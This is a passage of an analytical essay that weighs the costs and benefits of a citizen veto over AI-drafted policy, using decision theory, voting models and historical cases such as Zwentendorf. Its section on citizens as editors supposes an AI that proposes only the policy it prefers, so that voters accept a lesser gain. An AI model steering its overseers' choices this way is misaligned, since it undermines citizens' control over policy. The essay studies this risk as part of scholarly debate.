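Lawyers have long disagreed about a different veto, judicial review, which lets courts strike down laws passed by an elected legislature. The philosopher Jeremy Waldron argues that in a healthy democracy courts are no better than legislatures at deciding what rights people have, so nothing makes up for the loss of majority rule. In *The Core of an Uneasy Case for Judicial Review*, Fallon (2008) accepts for the sake of argument that courts are no better but still defends their veto. He argues that a law that violates a fundamental right is a worse mistake than a court decision that protects a right too broadly, so it can make sense to block a law if either the legislature or the court thinks it violates rights.

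Fallon compares this to a criminal jury. American federal courts require a unanimous jury of twelve and proof beyond reasonable doubt, even though majority verdicts and a lower standard of proof would produce more correct verdicts. They accept more mistakes in total to convict fewer innocent people, because convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one. Citizens could defend their veto in the same way, without claiming to judge policy better than the AI does.

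Fallon thinks most people would let three, five or perhaps nine guilty defendants go free to avoid convicting one innocent, but not thousands. In the example with one catastrophe in 10,000 proposals, citizens block about 2,800 good proposals for every catastrophe they stop. Fallon's argument that some errors are graver than others can't by itself justify a ratio like that, so the case for the veto still depends on C being enormous.

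His defence rests on four premises, which he thinks are probably true in most Western democracies but does not try to prove:

- Courts have a distinctive perspective and notice some serious threats to rights that legislatures miss.
- Legislative action is more likely than inaction to violate fundamental rights.
- Some rights are more important than others and deserve more protection.
- Designers can arrange judicial review so that the harm from protecting rights too much stays below the harm from protecting them too little.

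The first premise is the hardest to transfer to a citizen veto. Fallon needs it to explain why a second veto doesn't lead to more vetoes and finally a rule of unanimous consent. He answers that the benefits have to be balanced against the drawbacks, and that an extra veto makes most sense when its holder sees things that others overlook. Citizens may notice such things, since they know how a rule would work in their own street or trade. But if they learn what a proposal does mainly from the AI that wrote it, they add little.

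The fourth premise is close to the claim that V is positive, and Fallon offers no formula for checking it. Hutchinson (2008) makes a more basic objection, doubting that there are reliable grounds for calling any decision about rights correct. Without such grounds, he argues, every argument about outcomes rests on an argument about who should decide. This objection is weaker for catastrophes, because people who disagree about rights can usually agree that a famine is bad.

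Critics of precaution attack the second premise. Fallon concedes that it can fail, and cites *Dred Scott v. Sandford* (1857), in which the US Supreme Court protected an existing atrocity by ruling that Congress could not forbid slavery in the federal territories. He also says that his argument has no force when fundamental rights are at stake on both sides, since protecting one too much then means protecting the other too little.

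### Rejected proposals that would have averted a catastrophe

A veto on AI proposals can go wrong in the same way, because the status quo that a rejection preserves may be heading for disaster. Citizens might veto a pandemic plan a year before the pandemic, or a bank rescue a week before the collapse. The running sum doesn't reflect these losses because it values every good proposal at 1.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that regulatory choices carry risks on every side, so a rule of avoiding risk forbids inaction as well as action. In *The Constitution of Risk*, Adrian Vermeule extends this argument to constitutions, which he regards as devices for managing political risks. Precautionary drafters focus on a worst case such as dictatorship and, according to Harvard Law School's summary, act as if officials who could abuse their powers "will be certain to do so". Vermeule would have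 them weigh all the risks together. Posner, in *Adrian Vermeule on The Constitution of Risk*, illustrates the mistake with a court ruling against President Obama's appointments of officials during a Senate recess. The court seemed to fear that presidents would avoid the Senate altogether, and ignored the risk that important offices would stay empty.

In *Optimizing Constitutionalism*, Vermeule sorts the arguments against precautions into types, three of which apply to the citizen veto. The veto would be futile if citizens almost never recognised a catastrophic proposal. It may create risks elsewhere, as when citizens reject the pandemic plan. Or it may be perverse, bringing about the danger it was meant to prevent. For example, voters who reject every moderate repair to a failing pension system may end up with an emergency decree that nobody votes on.

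The risk of rejecting rescues can go into the sum. Let a be the share of proposals that would avert a catastrophe, let the stakes be C on both sides, and suppose that citizens reject these proposals as often as other good ones. For a very accurate AI:

V ≈ e·D·C − a·r·C − r·B

When C is very large, the gains lost by rejecting good ordinary policy hardly matter, and the veto is worth keeping only if e·D exceeds a·r. With a 70% detection rate, catastrophic proposals must be at least 0.29 times as common as proposals that would avert a catastrophe. With a 5% detection rate, they must be four times as common. If one proposal in 10,000 is catastrophic, the lost gains from ordinary policy still matter and raise the threshold at 70% detection to about 0.39.

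Raising C, the size of the worst case, no longer makes the veto worth keeping if accepting and rejecting both carry an open-ended risk, because C multiplies both sides. The decision then depends on how often each kind of proposal occurs and how well citizens tell them apart. This also answers Weitzman's worry about remedies with fat tails.

Nobody has measured a or e. There are reasons to expect a to be small. Avoiding disaster seldom depends on adopting one particular proposal, and a status quo that people have lived under for decades has been tested in a way that a new policy hasn't. Those reasons weaken when conditions change quickly, because the status quo is then untested too. In *Precautionary Constitutionalism*, Vermeule relates the critics' point that the status quo can carry the same kinds of risk that worry advocates of precaution.

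Letting the AI resubmit rejected proposals strengthens the case for the veto if citizens can recognise catastrophes, and weakens it if they can't. Suppose each rejected proposal can get one more vote, and the two votes are independent. Citizens with the example's error rates would reject an averting proposal both times only 4% of the time, and would still stop a catastrophic one 49% of the time. For the veto to be worth keeping, catastrophic proposals would then have to be only 0.08 times as common as averting ones, compared with 0.29 before. For citizens who stop just 5% of catastrophes at each vote, the requirement would rise from four times as common to sixteen. This assumes that the disaster doesn't happen before the second vote.

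Critics of precaution need evidence too. *A Fox in the Hedges*, a highly sceptical review of Vermeule's book, objects that he keeps returning to the possibility that limits on presidential power might provoke presidential abuses, although he concedes that this is remote. Imagining that citizens might veto a policy that would have prevented a disaster is no better as evidence than imagining that they might stop a catastrophe. Vermeule's method of weighing every risk requires including both a and e in the sum, and it doesn't show that the veto should be abolished.

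### Austria's unopened nuclear plant

Austrian voters took out insurance of this kind in 1978, when they narrowly rejected the opening of a finished nuclear power plant at Zwentendorf. According to the House of Austrian History's *Preventing the Nuclear Power Plant*, the company behind the plant had promised in a television advertisement that nuclear power would keep the electricity supply uninterrupted and protect Austria from extortion by oil producers. Supporters thus presented the plant as protection against a danger, while opponents thought the plant itself was dangerous. Some people may have been voting on Chancellor Bruno Kreisky instead, since he had linked his political future to a yes.

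The plant cost 14 billion schillings (€1.02 billion) in total, including maintenance and liquidation, according to Zwentendorf Nuclear Power Plant's *After the referendum*. The insurance premium was the value of the electricity the plant would have produced, minus the cost of running it, plus the cost of looking after it while idle. This differs from the total cost because Austria had already spent much of the money when it voted, but the two amounts were probably similar if Zwentendorf was worth building at its price. A premium of €1 billion would be fair insurance against an accident costing €100 billion if the chance of one over the plant's lifetime was about 1%.

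Germany's later exit from nuclear power better shows what such a premium can include. *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2022) uses hourly power plant data and machine learning to estimate what would have happened if Germany had not shut more than half of its nuclear capacity after the 2011 Fukushima accident. Coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost electricity. The paper estimates that the phase-out cost society €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths due to air pollution.

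*The costs of nuclear phase-out in Germany* (Toulouse School of Economics, 2020) estimates the benefit of avoiding accidents and waste by closing the reactors at around $3 per megawatt-hour, or less than $200 million a year. The benefit would have to be at least 15 times larger than this to match the low end of the cost estimate, and about 40 times larger to match the high end.

The German government acted without a referendum and closed working reactors rather than blocking a new one, so the case can't be used to estimate r or D, but it does give a rough scale for Austria. A plant of Zwentendorf's size, about 700 megawatts, would produce some 5 terawatt-hours a year. At $3 per megawatt-hour, avoiding its risks was worth about $15 million a year, or $600 million over forty years. That is less than the plant cost, though not by a huge margin. But if fossil fuels replaced the power and did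 as much damage per unit as in Germany, the vote cost Austria about €0.3 billion to €0.8 billion a year, and the premium would have passed the plant's cost within four years. Austria's energy mix and population differ from Germany's, so only the order of magnitude could carry over.

A defender of the vote can reply, as Weitzman argued, that the $3 figure depends on accident probabilities that can't be estimated reliably from a short record of accidents. That is a good reason to distrust the figure, but it doesn't show that the figure is 40 times too low. The closures also carried a risk of catastrophe. The Toulouse article, which describes an earlier version of the German study, reports that they added 36 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, and climate change was Weitzman's main example of an open-ended risk.

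Voters probably don't weigh the two sides equally. The same article contrasts the dispersed deaths from air pollution, which the earlier version put at 1,100 a year, with a reactor meltdown that news channels show around the clock. In 2020, 81% of Germans still supported the nuclear exit. If citizens generally notice a concentrated disaster more readily than scattered deaths, they will tend to give up too much to guard against the disaster and to veto proposals that would prevent the deaths.

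Austria also gave up the chance to reverse its decision. Parliament banned nuclear energy in December 1978. In March 1985 the shareholders agreed to liquidate the company, which began selling fuel rods and other parts, and the trained staff found other jobs. The Chernobyl accident thirteen months later provided the kind of information that makes waiting valuable in Arrow and Fisher's model, and it turned Austrians against nuclear power for good. If the news had been reassuring instead, Austria would have had no plant left to open.

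## The case for changing how easily citizens can reject

The critics and the defenders both take citizens' error rates as given. A third group would instead change how much opposition it takes to reject a proposal. Austrian voters rejected the Zwentendorf nuclear plant so narrowly that it would have opened if a veto had required 55% of the votes. A government could raise the required share as its AI's proposals improved and lower it if they became more dangerous.

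### Threshold and sensitivity

Psychologists describe this kind of choice with signal detection theory, a model of how people sort ambiguous signals into two categories. *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* (Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a commuter who looks at the sky each morning and decides whether to cycle or drive. Rainy and dry days can look the same in the morning, so however dark the sky has to be before she drives, she will sometimes cycle and get wet, and sometimes drive on a day that stays dry.

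Suppose everything citizens learn about a proposal adds up to a single number, the strength of the evidence against it. This number follows a bell curve centred on 0 for good proposals, and one of the same width centred on a higher number for bad proposals. The curves overlap because some good proposals look suspicious and some bad ones look fine. The threshold is the number above which citizens reject a proposal, and sensitivity is the distance between the centres of the curves.

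In the running example, citizens reject 20% of good proposals, which puts the threshold 0.84 standard deviations above the centre of the good curve. They reject 70% of bad ones, so the threshold is 0.52 standard deviations below the centre of the bad curve. Sensitivity is the sum of these distances, about 1.37.

If citizens raised their threshold to 2, they would reject only 2% of good proposals but catch only 26% of bad ones. To catch 70% of bad proposals while rejecting 5% of good ones, they would need a sensitivity of about 2.17. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1984) draws the same distinction between sensitivity and threshold for firms and bureaucracies, describing a screen as more or less discriminating and, separately, as slacker or tighter.

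### The best threshold

Suppose citizens see evidence of a particular strength. If they reject every proposal with that evidence, they forgo the gains from the good ones among them and avoid the losses from the bad ones. Rejecting is worthwhile when the losses are larger. Assume that catastrophic proposals look like other bad ones, and call the heights of the two curves at that point f(bad) and f(good). Citizens should then reject if:

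f(bad) / f(good) > q·B / (b·L + e·C)

The left side measures how strongly the evidence favours "bad" over "good". The right side is the expected gain from good proposals divided by the expected loss from bad ones. The best threshold is where the two curves cross after scaling each by how common its kind of proposal is and how much is at stake. *Stimulus uncertainty and relative reward rates determine adaptive responding in perceptual decision-making* uses the same rule as a benchmark for how well animals choose.

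At the example's threshold, the evidence is 1.24 times as likely to come from a bad proposal as from a good one. This threshold is ideal when about 71% of proposals are good. The table covers other cases, with sensitivity held at 1.37.

| Proposal accuracy (q) | How strongly evidence must favour "bad" | Good proposals vetoed | Bad proposals vetoed | V at the best threshold | V at the example's threshold |
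|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.75 to 1 | 32% | 81% | +0.46 | +0.44 |
| 0.875 | 3.5 to 1 | 5.5% | 41% | +0.05 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 49.5 to 1 | 0.02% | 1.5% | +0.0001 | −0.18 |
| 0.99, with one proposal in 10,000 catastrophic | 0.97 to 1 | 25% | 76% | +0.52 | +0.52 |

With an ideal threshold, the critics' loss of 0.18 disappears at 99% accuracy with no catastrophes. Citizens reject about one good proposal in 5,000, and the veto neither helps nor hurts. Apart from the burden of reviewing, a veto with an ideal threshold can never have a negative value, because citizens could always choose never to reject. In this model, then, the critics' loss comes from a badly set threshold. Their argument about the time voting takes is still a good one. Even a perfect veto, which stopped every bad proposal and no good one, would add only 0.02 units per proposal at 99% accuracy. If each vote took away a tenth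 of a good proposal's value, no threshold could make the veto worthwhile.

In the last row, catastrophes make up only one proposal in 10,000, but they raise the expected loss from 0.02 to 1.02 units per proposal and move the best threshold from 3.54 back to 0.66, slightly below where it began. An AI that is right 99% of the time would then warrant more suspicion than the voters in the running example show.

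*Beyond AI advice* (2026) models a person taking advice from an AI and finds that accepting advice more readily helps when the AI is more accurate than the person, and can hurt when the person is more accurate. It can help even if the person is poor at telling good advice from bad. This comparison considers only accuracy, so it gives the right answer for a citizen veto only if no error is much worse than the others.

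Changing the threshold therefore doesn't settle the dispute between critics and defenders, since the right setting depends on how common catastrophes are. At 99% accuracy, wrongly choosing the lenient threshold lowers V more than wrongly choosing the strict one. If citizens adopt the lenient threshold and one proposal in 10,000 is catastrophic, V is about +0.01 when it could have been +0.52. If they adopt the strict threshold and there are no catastrophes, V is −0.24 when it could have been zero.

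When the risk of catastrophe is uncertain, it is better to average the possible risks and then choose a threshold than to average the best threshold for each risk. Suppose people think it equally likely that no proposals are catastrophic and that one in 5,000 is. The best thresholds for those two cases are 3.54 and 0.16, and a threshold halfway between them would give an average V of +0.29. Averaging the two risks first, to one in 10,000, and then choosing the best threshold gives +0.52. Lynn and colleagues show the same thing with a cyclist, whose best threshold for an average soaking isn't midway between the best ones for light and heavy rain. A small chance of an enormous loss should count for more than it does when the two thresholds are averaged.

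### How many approvals to require

A government can't directly adjust the threshold each citizen uses to judge a proposal, but it can adjust how many votes the proposal needs. Sah and Stiglitz (1988) work out the best number in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*.

In their model, a committee of n members votes on each project and accepts it if at least k approve. Each member approves a good project with probability p1 and a bad one with a lower probability, p2, and members' errors are independent. The quality of the whole set of projects enters through one number, β, which in the notation used so far is the expected loss from bad proposals divided by the expected gain from good ones:

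β = (b·L + e·C) / (q·B)

If β is 1, a project picked at random and adopted without scrutiny is worth nothing on average. Better portfolios have a smaller β.

Each approval is evidence that the project is good, since it is p1/p2 times as likely for a good project as for a bad one. Each disapproval is evidence against it, by a factor of (1 − p1)/(1 − p2). The best k is the smallest number of approvals for which the combined evidence is at least β:

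(p1/p2)^k × ((1 − p1)/(1 − p2))^(n − k) ≥ β

This is the same rule for the best threshold, with a vote count in place of the bell curves. Suppose each member of a five-person committee has the error rates of the running example, so p1 is 0.8 and p2 is 0.3. Each approval multiplies the odds that a project is good by 2.67, and each disapproval multiplies them by 0.29. Together, three approvals and two disapprovals multiply the odds by 1.55, two approvals and three disapprovals by 0.17, and one approval and four disapprovals by 0.018.

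When 60% of proposals are good, β is 1.33 and the committee should require three approvals, a simple majority. When 99% are good, β is 0.020 and two approvals are enough. At 99.9%, one is enough. Sah and Stiglitz prove that, in general, a worse portfolio calls for a larger consensus. When most projects are good, even one that gets a lukewarm vote is usually good, so the committee should require less agreement. If one proposal in 10,000 is catastrophic, β with 99% good proposals rises to 1.03 and the committee should again require three approvals.

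At the extreme, the committee should accept everything. This happens when a project is still worth adopting after every member has voted against it:

((1 − p1)/(1 − p2))^n > β

Accuracy has to exceed about 99.9% for the committee of five and 87.5% for a committee of one. The second figure is the critics' break-even accuracy, so their calculation treats the whole electorate as a single judge whose one vote is final. Any body that can count its votes and change how many it requires has more options than a single judge.

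In the model, members behave the same way when the rule changes. Sah and Stiglitz show that this assumption is reasonable if each member approves more than half of good projects and fewer than half of bad ones, and chooses only between voting with her judgement and voting against it. Voters in a referendum have other motives, and some may vote no in protest if they know that a veto needs a large majority and will probably fail.

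### What changes with many voters

The accept-everything condition almost never holds for a large electorate whose members judge independently. Suppose 1,001 voters each approve 60% of good proposals and 45% of bad ones, so that each voter can barely tell good from bad. A majority vote would still reject almost no good proposals and pass fewer than one in 1,000 bad ones. Accepting every proposal regardless of the vote would be right only if β were below 10⁻¹³⁸.

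The required majority hardly needs to change either. The best number of approvals is 527 out of 1,001 when 60% of proposals are good and 520 when 99% are. Sah and Stiglitz note that a committee approaches perfect decisions as it grows, as long as the required share of approvals is between p2 and p1. But perfect decisions would take more time than they are worth, because every member has to evaluate every project, and this time is central to their analysis.

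In a large electorate, then, it matters most that the bar falls between the share of voters who approve bad proposals and the share who approve good ones. A 50% bar can fall outside that range. Suppose voters distrust AI and approve only 45% of good proposals and 30% of bad ones. These 1,001 voters are about as good at telling the two apart as before, but a simple majority would now reject more than 999 good proposals in 1,000. If a veto instead required 63% of voters to reject a proposal, they would make almost no mistakes. So if citizens reject far too many good proposals, as American towns may have done with fluoridation, the cause could be a voting rule that doesn't allow for their caution.

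Real voters share many of their mistakes, so a large electorate loses most of the accuracy it would have if they judged independently. An electorate that wrongly vetoes one good proposal in five and fails to veto three bad ones in ten does no better than about 20 independent 60–45 voters. At that level of sensitivity, the choice of threshold matters a great deal.

Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, tested how much a better voting rule can help when judges share mistakes. They collected 174,384 votes from 28 language models, which accepted or rejected factual claims, solutions to maths problems, computer programs and answers to trick questions. They measured each model's error rates on half of the items, used these to choose how many approvals a committee of three to nine models should require, and tested the choice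 on the other half. They varied the cost-weighted odds that an item was bad, which correspond to β, from a quarter to four.

Setting the number of required approvals based on the costs of errors reduced losses by about 13% compared with a simple majority, even though the calculation wrongly assumed that errors were independent. Accounting for shared errors raised the reduction to about 16%. This supports adjusting the required majority, but the gain is modest, and Li and Hai could measure error rates only because they had an answer key. A government would have to guess its citizens' error rates before it could choose the right majority.

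Ireland and Denmark already require more than a simple majority to reject a law by popular vote. Under Article 47 of the Irish constitution, quoted in International IDEA's *Quorum requirements for a referendum to be valid*, an ordinary bill is "vetoed by the people" only if a majority votes against it and that majority amounts to at least a third of all registered voters. Denmark's threshold is 30% of everyone entitled to vote, according to International IDEA. If half of the electorate turns out, opponents need two-thirds of the votes in Ireland and 60% in Denmark, and an Irish veto is impossible if turnout is below a third.

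These bars depend on turnout, which measures public interest and has little to do with how dangerous a law is. If a catastrophic clause were hidden in a dull technical bill, few people would vote, so the clause would be especially hard to stop.

A government can also make rejection harder by letting rejected proposals return for another vote. Sah and Stiglitz use the word polyarchy for an organisation that adopts a project as soon as any one of its units approves, and they find that a better portfolio of projects justifies more units. In the running example, a proposal should get one vote when 60% of proposals are good, up to two when 90% are, and up to four when 99% are. With one catastrophe in 10,000, it should get only one vote, even at 99%. These figures assume that votes are independent, but a second vote on the same text would probably repeat many of the first one's mistakes.

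Making adoption easier may also change what drafters propose. Sah and Stiglitz expect inventors to come up with the kinds of projects most likely to pass. If a government made rejection harder because its AI was accurate, it would remove some of the pressure to keep the AI accurate.

### Voting only on high-stakes proposals

A single bar for all proposals has to be strict enough to guard against catastrophes, which makes it too strict for proposals that carry no such risk. Citizens could instead vote only on high-stakes proposals and let the rest take effect.

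Suppose sorters label 5% of proposals high-stakes, every catastrophic proposal is among them, and citizens vote only on those. At 99% accuracy, with one catastrophe in 10,000 and the example's error rates, V is +0.69, compared with +0.52 if citizens voted on everything. Citizens would still stop 70% of catastrophes but would wrongly veto only one good proposal in 100. They would also have far less to read, since an AI that produced 200 proposals a year would require only ten votes, about the Swiss pace.

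The best threshold for those votes might be very strict. One high-stakes proposal in 500 would be catastrophic, making the average loss 20 units per high-stakes proposal. If a good proposal were still worth only 1 unit, citizens would do best to reject 94% of the good ones to stop 99.8% of the catastrophes. But high-stakes proposals, such as a pandemic plan, can also do unusual good. If a good one were worth 20 units, the best threshold would again reject about one in four good proposals.

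Selective review is weakest at the sorting stage, because citizens never review a catastrophic proposal that sorters have labelled routine. In this example, selective review beats voting on everything only if sorters recognise at least three-quarters of the catastrophic proposals as high-stakes. If the burden of each vote equals a tenth of a good proposal's value, they need to recognise about 61%. Sorters also have their own threshold and sensitivity, and their mistakes are harder for the public to notice than mistakes in a referendum.

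The AI could itself send citizens the proposals it is least sure about. Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, study a system that decides clear cases automatically and sends the doubtful ones to people. If the goal is to be right as often as possible, the most useful cases to review are those where the machine is closest to 50% sure, and reviewing more cases soon adds little. For a system that matches duplicate records, they estimated that reviewing under 3% of cases would bring its score on a common accuracy measure above 0.985 out of 1. They assume that the reviewers never err and that the machine's confidence is accurate.

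Neither assumption fits policy well, and a system that sent citizens only doubtful cases would miss the ones that matter most. One proposal might be equally likely to bring a gain of 1 or a loss of 2, while another has a 99.99% chance of a gain of 1 and a 0.01% chance of a loss of 10,000. A perfect reviewer's check is worth half a unit for the first proposal and a whole unit for the second. The AI would still send citizens the first and adopt the second without review, because the second is less doubtful.

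The AI's confidence may also be wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) derives a rule under which people defer to the AI when its confidence is above a certain level and otherwise decide for themselves. The rule's benefit depends on how well the AI's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. An AI that drafted a disastrous proposal by mistake probably failed to detect the mistake, so its confidence would be least useful for these proposals.

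A constitution can instead use a bill's subject to decide whether voters can reject it. Denmark's allows a third of the members of parliament to send a bill to a referendum if they ask within three weekdays of its passing. It exempts budgets, taxes, civil service pay and pensions, naturalisation, expropriation and bills that carry out existing treaties, according to International IDEA. Anyone can check whether a bill is a tax bill, so the government would find it hard to mislabel a bill to avoid a vote. But a tax or expropriation law can ruin a country, and these exemptions would prevent voters from rejecting it.

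In Ireland, if members of parliament petition against a bill, the President decides whether it is of "such national importance" that the people should be consulted, according to International IDEA's *Issues in relation to which referendums are optional at the national level*. No such referendum has ever taken place, according to ElectionsIreland.org's *Referendums*. This could mean that no bill has deserved one, or that the procedure is too hard to start.

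Under American environmental law, a dangerous project can be classed as routine. Federal agencies must write a full impact statement for actions that may have significant effects, and a shorter assessment if they are unsure. Unless there are extraordinary circumstances, they can skip both for a "categorical exclusion", a type of action that normally has no significant effect. The Council on Environmental Quality's *Report Regarding the Minerals Management Service's National Environmental Policy Act Policies* (2010) examined how the agency in charge of offshore drilling had applied these rules before the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in April 2010, killing eleven people and causing a huge oil spill.

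The agency had written two impact statements and an assessment at earlier stages, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The 2010 Oil Spill*. It then excluded from such review the exploration plan for the well itself, the first stage at which anyone would drill. The two statements, one on drilling in the Gulf and one on the national leasing programme, both dated from April 2007 (Federal Register notice on Justia, 2010), so they were three years old at the time of the explosion.

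A type of action can be harmless in almost every case and still cause a catastrophe, so a definition based on what normally happens will miss rare disasters. A fuller review might not have prevented this one, since a review of likely environmental effects could have missed the faults in the well. The Council recommended that the agency reconsider its exclusions, because deepwater drilling had become more complex and risky, and that it analyse unlikely but catastrophic spills. The Council did not judge whether the agency's analyses were adequate.

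The Council also wanted Congress to remove a deadline that gave the agency only 30 days to approve or reject an exploration plan. A single office that sorted 200 AI proposals a year would have less than two days for each.

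## The case that accuracy is the wrong test of a citizen veto

Some democratic theorists argue that citizens have authority over the rules they live under, so rejecting a policy may be a use of that authority rather than a failed attempt to spot bad policy. Similarly, a homeowner may regret turning down an architect's excellent plan for an extension, but the architect still has no right to build it.

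This view contains two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that citizens' informed preferences determine whether a proposal is good. If so, some apparent false rejections are not mistakes. The second is that the veto is valuable whatever its results, so it could be worth keeping even if every rejection were a mistake.

### Citizens as editors

The philosopher Philip Pettit compares citizens to the editors of a newspaper. His *Two-dimensional Democracy and the International Domain* (2004) distinguishes an authorial role, in which people generate policies through elections and referendums, from an editorial role, in which they challenge government decisions and get them amended or rejected. He finds the idea in James Harrington, a seventeenth-century English theorist who wanted a small senate to propose laws and a popular assembly to accept or reject them. If an AI replaced the senate,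 Harrington's design would be very close to a citizen veto.

Editors reject or change some articles, and writers censor themselves to avoid this. Editors also share responsibility for articles they never touch, because they could have stopped them. Pettit calls this last kind of influence virtual control. Citizens with a veto would have it over every law, even if the AI became so accurate that they never rejected anything. The net value of the veto, V, leaves out virtual control because it counts only the proposals that citizens reject.

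V also leaves out self-censorship, because it assumes that proposals are equally accurate with and without a veto. Suppose 99% of proposals are good, partly because the people who run the AI fear rejection. With the error rates of the running example, citizens with a veto gain 0.79 units per proposal. If fewer than about 93% of proposals would be good without the veto, citizens would gain less than that by adopting everything, so the veto would be worth keeping for its results alone.

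Pettit argues in *On the People's Terms* that people can be free under a state that coerces them if they share equally in controlling those in power, because the state then does not dominate them. Domination here means having the power to interfere arbitrarily in someone's life, whether or not one uses it, so a kind master still dominates his slave. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, applies this to AI and concludes that even a perfectly benevolent superintelligent governor would dominate citizens who could not effectively contest its decisions, however good its proposals were.

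Pettit's theory supports a citizen veto less firmly than the comparison with editors suggests. He wants the editorial role partly to prevent "false positives", meaning policies that serve a faction and that commonly accepted reasons don't support. Another filter could in principle do this better. He also lets individuals and groups challenge a law before an impartial judge, partly as protection against the majority, whereas a national vote is decided by the majority. IEET, discussing his theory, describes the "sticky minority", a group that the majority consistently outvotes. Such a group would have little control over AI proposals even if the electorate as a whole had a great deal.

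Citizens with a veto also cannot ask for changes to a proposal. Suppose one policy would bring them a gain of 10 and another a gain of 1. An AI that prefers the second can choose to propose only that one, and well-informed citizens would accept it because it beats the status quo. The veto stops the AI from making them worse off but gives them little say over the direction of policy.

### Equal say

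Other defenders care most about equality among citizens. Jeremy Waldron values majority voting because it gives each person's view as much weight as possible while weighting all views equally. Thomas Christiano, as Rost summarises him, holds that institutions must treat people as equals in ways that those people can recognise. A vote meets this condition easily, since anyone can see that each ballot counts once.

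An AI that inferred what the public wants might satisfy people's preferences better than a vote, but Revel and Pénigaud (2025) argue in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* that citizens could not verify that it had given everyone's views equal weight. Revel and Pénigaud would let AI summarise public opinion and help people reflect on it, but they oppose making its conclusions binding. A citizen veto formally meets that demand, because no proposal binds anyone until citizens accept it.

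Equality may be a weak argument against rule by an AI, however. Lechterman points out in *The Perfect Politician* that an AI would not live among people as a social superior or collect privileges, as a dictator does. Citizens would also have equal power over policy if none of them had any.

That reply works only if nobody controls the AI, and few people would find such an AI reassuring. In practice some people would train it, instruct it and decide when to replace it, and they would have power over everyone else. *Epistocratic Paternalism* (Estlund, 2019) describes democracy as symmetrical subjection, in which nobody has legal power over another person who lacks the same power in return. Removing the veto would end that symmetry between the AI's operators and the public, however good the proposals were.

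### Rejections that citizens would stand by

Under the definition used so far, a proposal is good if informed citizens would prefer it to the status quo. If someone scores proposals by health, income or expert opinion instead, some rejections will look like mistakes even though citizens would still reject those proposals after studying them.

Suppose that 900 of 1,000 proposals are good by such a measure, and that citizens veto 180 of them along with 70 of the 100 bad ones. V appears to be −0.04. But if citizens would stand by half of the 180 rejections, those 90 proposals count as bad. V is then +0.23 if the 90 would have done as much harm as other bad proposals, and +0.05 if they would have left citizens no better or worse off.

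Suppose the AI's measured accuracy is 100%, so every veto looks like a mistake, and bad proposals do twice as much harm as good ones do good. The veto is still worth having if citizens would stand by more than a third of those apparent mistakes. A veto that looks correct can also turn out to be a mistake. For example, citizens may reject a plan for a shorter working week that scores badly on income, although they would have been glad of it.

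A deliberative poll could help separate the two kinds of rejection. As Revel and Pénigaud explain, researchers poll a random sample of the public, let its members learn about the question and discuss it, then poll them again. If the sample came to support a proposal that the electorate had rejected, the rejection was probably a mistake by citizens' own standards. The method estimates what people would think under better conditions, which is not the same as what they do think.

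There may not always be a correct answer to estimate. When American towns favoured fluoridation in polls and then voted it down, it isn't obvious which preference was the informed one. Majorities can also be inconsistent. Suppose a third of voters rank three policies A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. If A is the status quo, the AI could propose C, then B, then A, and two-thirds of voters would have an informed preference for each proposal over the policy it replaced. The third proposal would leave everyone where they started, but the sum would include three gains.

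If the right decision is defined as whatever the majority decides, citizens can never wrongly reject a policy, but praising them for judging well also becomes pointless. Schamberger (2021), in *The metaethical dilemma of epistemic democracy*, doubts that this definition is compatible with the claim that democracies tend to reach correct decisions. It also fits badly with the fact that people sometimes regret how they voted.

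If informed preferences are the standard, the critics' argument still applies, but only after an AI has learned those preferences. The AI would then stop proposing things that informed citizens would refuse. The remaining false rejections would be real mistakes, caused by rumour, haste or a misread text, and as proposals improved, the veto would again have fewer bad ones to block.

### A value that does not depend on results

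If the veto has value whatever its results, its net value becomes V + K, where K is the value per proposal that citizens get from having the veto, in the same units as the gain from a good proposal. When nearly every proposal is good and none is catastrophic, V is close to −r·B, so K has to exceed about r·B for the net value to be positive. In the running example, r·B is 0.2, so citizens would have to value having the veto over five proposals more than they value one good policy.

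| Situation, with no catastrophic proposals | K needed to justify the veto |
|---|---|
| 90% of proposals are good | 0.04 |
| 99% are good | 0.18 |
| All are good | 0.20 |
| All are good, and each vote takes up a tenth of a good proposal's value | 0.30 |
| All are good, and citizens reject 59% of them, as in the early fluoridation votes | 0.59 |

These amounts may be small in money. If a good proposal is worth a hundredth of a percent of a year's national income, a K of 0.2 comes to about €1 per proposal for someone who earns €50,000 a year. That person would have to value the veto at €10 a year at the Swiss pace of ten votes a year, or at €200 if the AI produced 200 proposals a year.

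People probably value being able to refuse laws in general, rather than each opportunity separately. If so, K per proposal at 200 proposals a year would be a twentieth of what it was at ten. The veto would then become harder to justify on these grounds as the AI produced more proposals, even if its accuracy stayed the same.

Citizens can also get much of K without the full loss, because virtual control requires only that they could reject a law. Under a petition system, if they rejected only 2.5% of AI proposals, as the Swiss do with parliament's decisions, they would forgo at most 0.025 units per proposal, an eighth of the loss in the running example. So the view that the veto matters for its own sake is a better argument for a petition system than for a vote on every proposal.

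The right to challenge must still work in practice. Rost cites the European Union, where national parliaments can object to a draft law because they think its subject should be left to member states. In 2012, twelve of them objected to a regulation on collective action, and the European Commission withdrew it. But the Commission could have kept the proposal, and it attributed the withdrawal to a lack of support among governments.

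K may also shrink as the AI becomes more capable. Rost argues that people can contest power only if they can tell when an interference is arbitrary, which citizens may be unable to do if the AI's reasoning is beyond them. Revel and Pénigaud add that people cannot give informed consent to something they don't understand. If voters couldn't understand a law, their approval would be a formality. They could still stop the law by voting no, so they would keep some control, but a cruder kind than an editor has.

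### The instrumentalist answer

Instrumentalists judge a way of making decisions by its results compared with the alternatives. Arneson (2009) opens *Democracy is not intrinsically just* with a line from a Brecht play, that things should belong to "people who are good for them", and applies it to political power. He argues that a vote helps decide how other people must live, and that nobody has a basic right to that kind of power, so institutions should assign it in whatever way gives people the best results.

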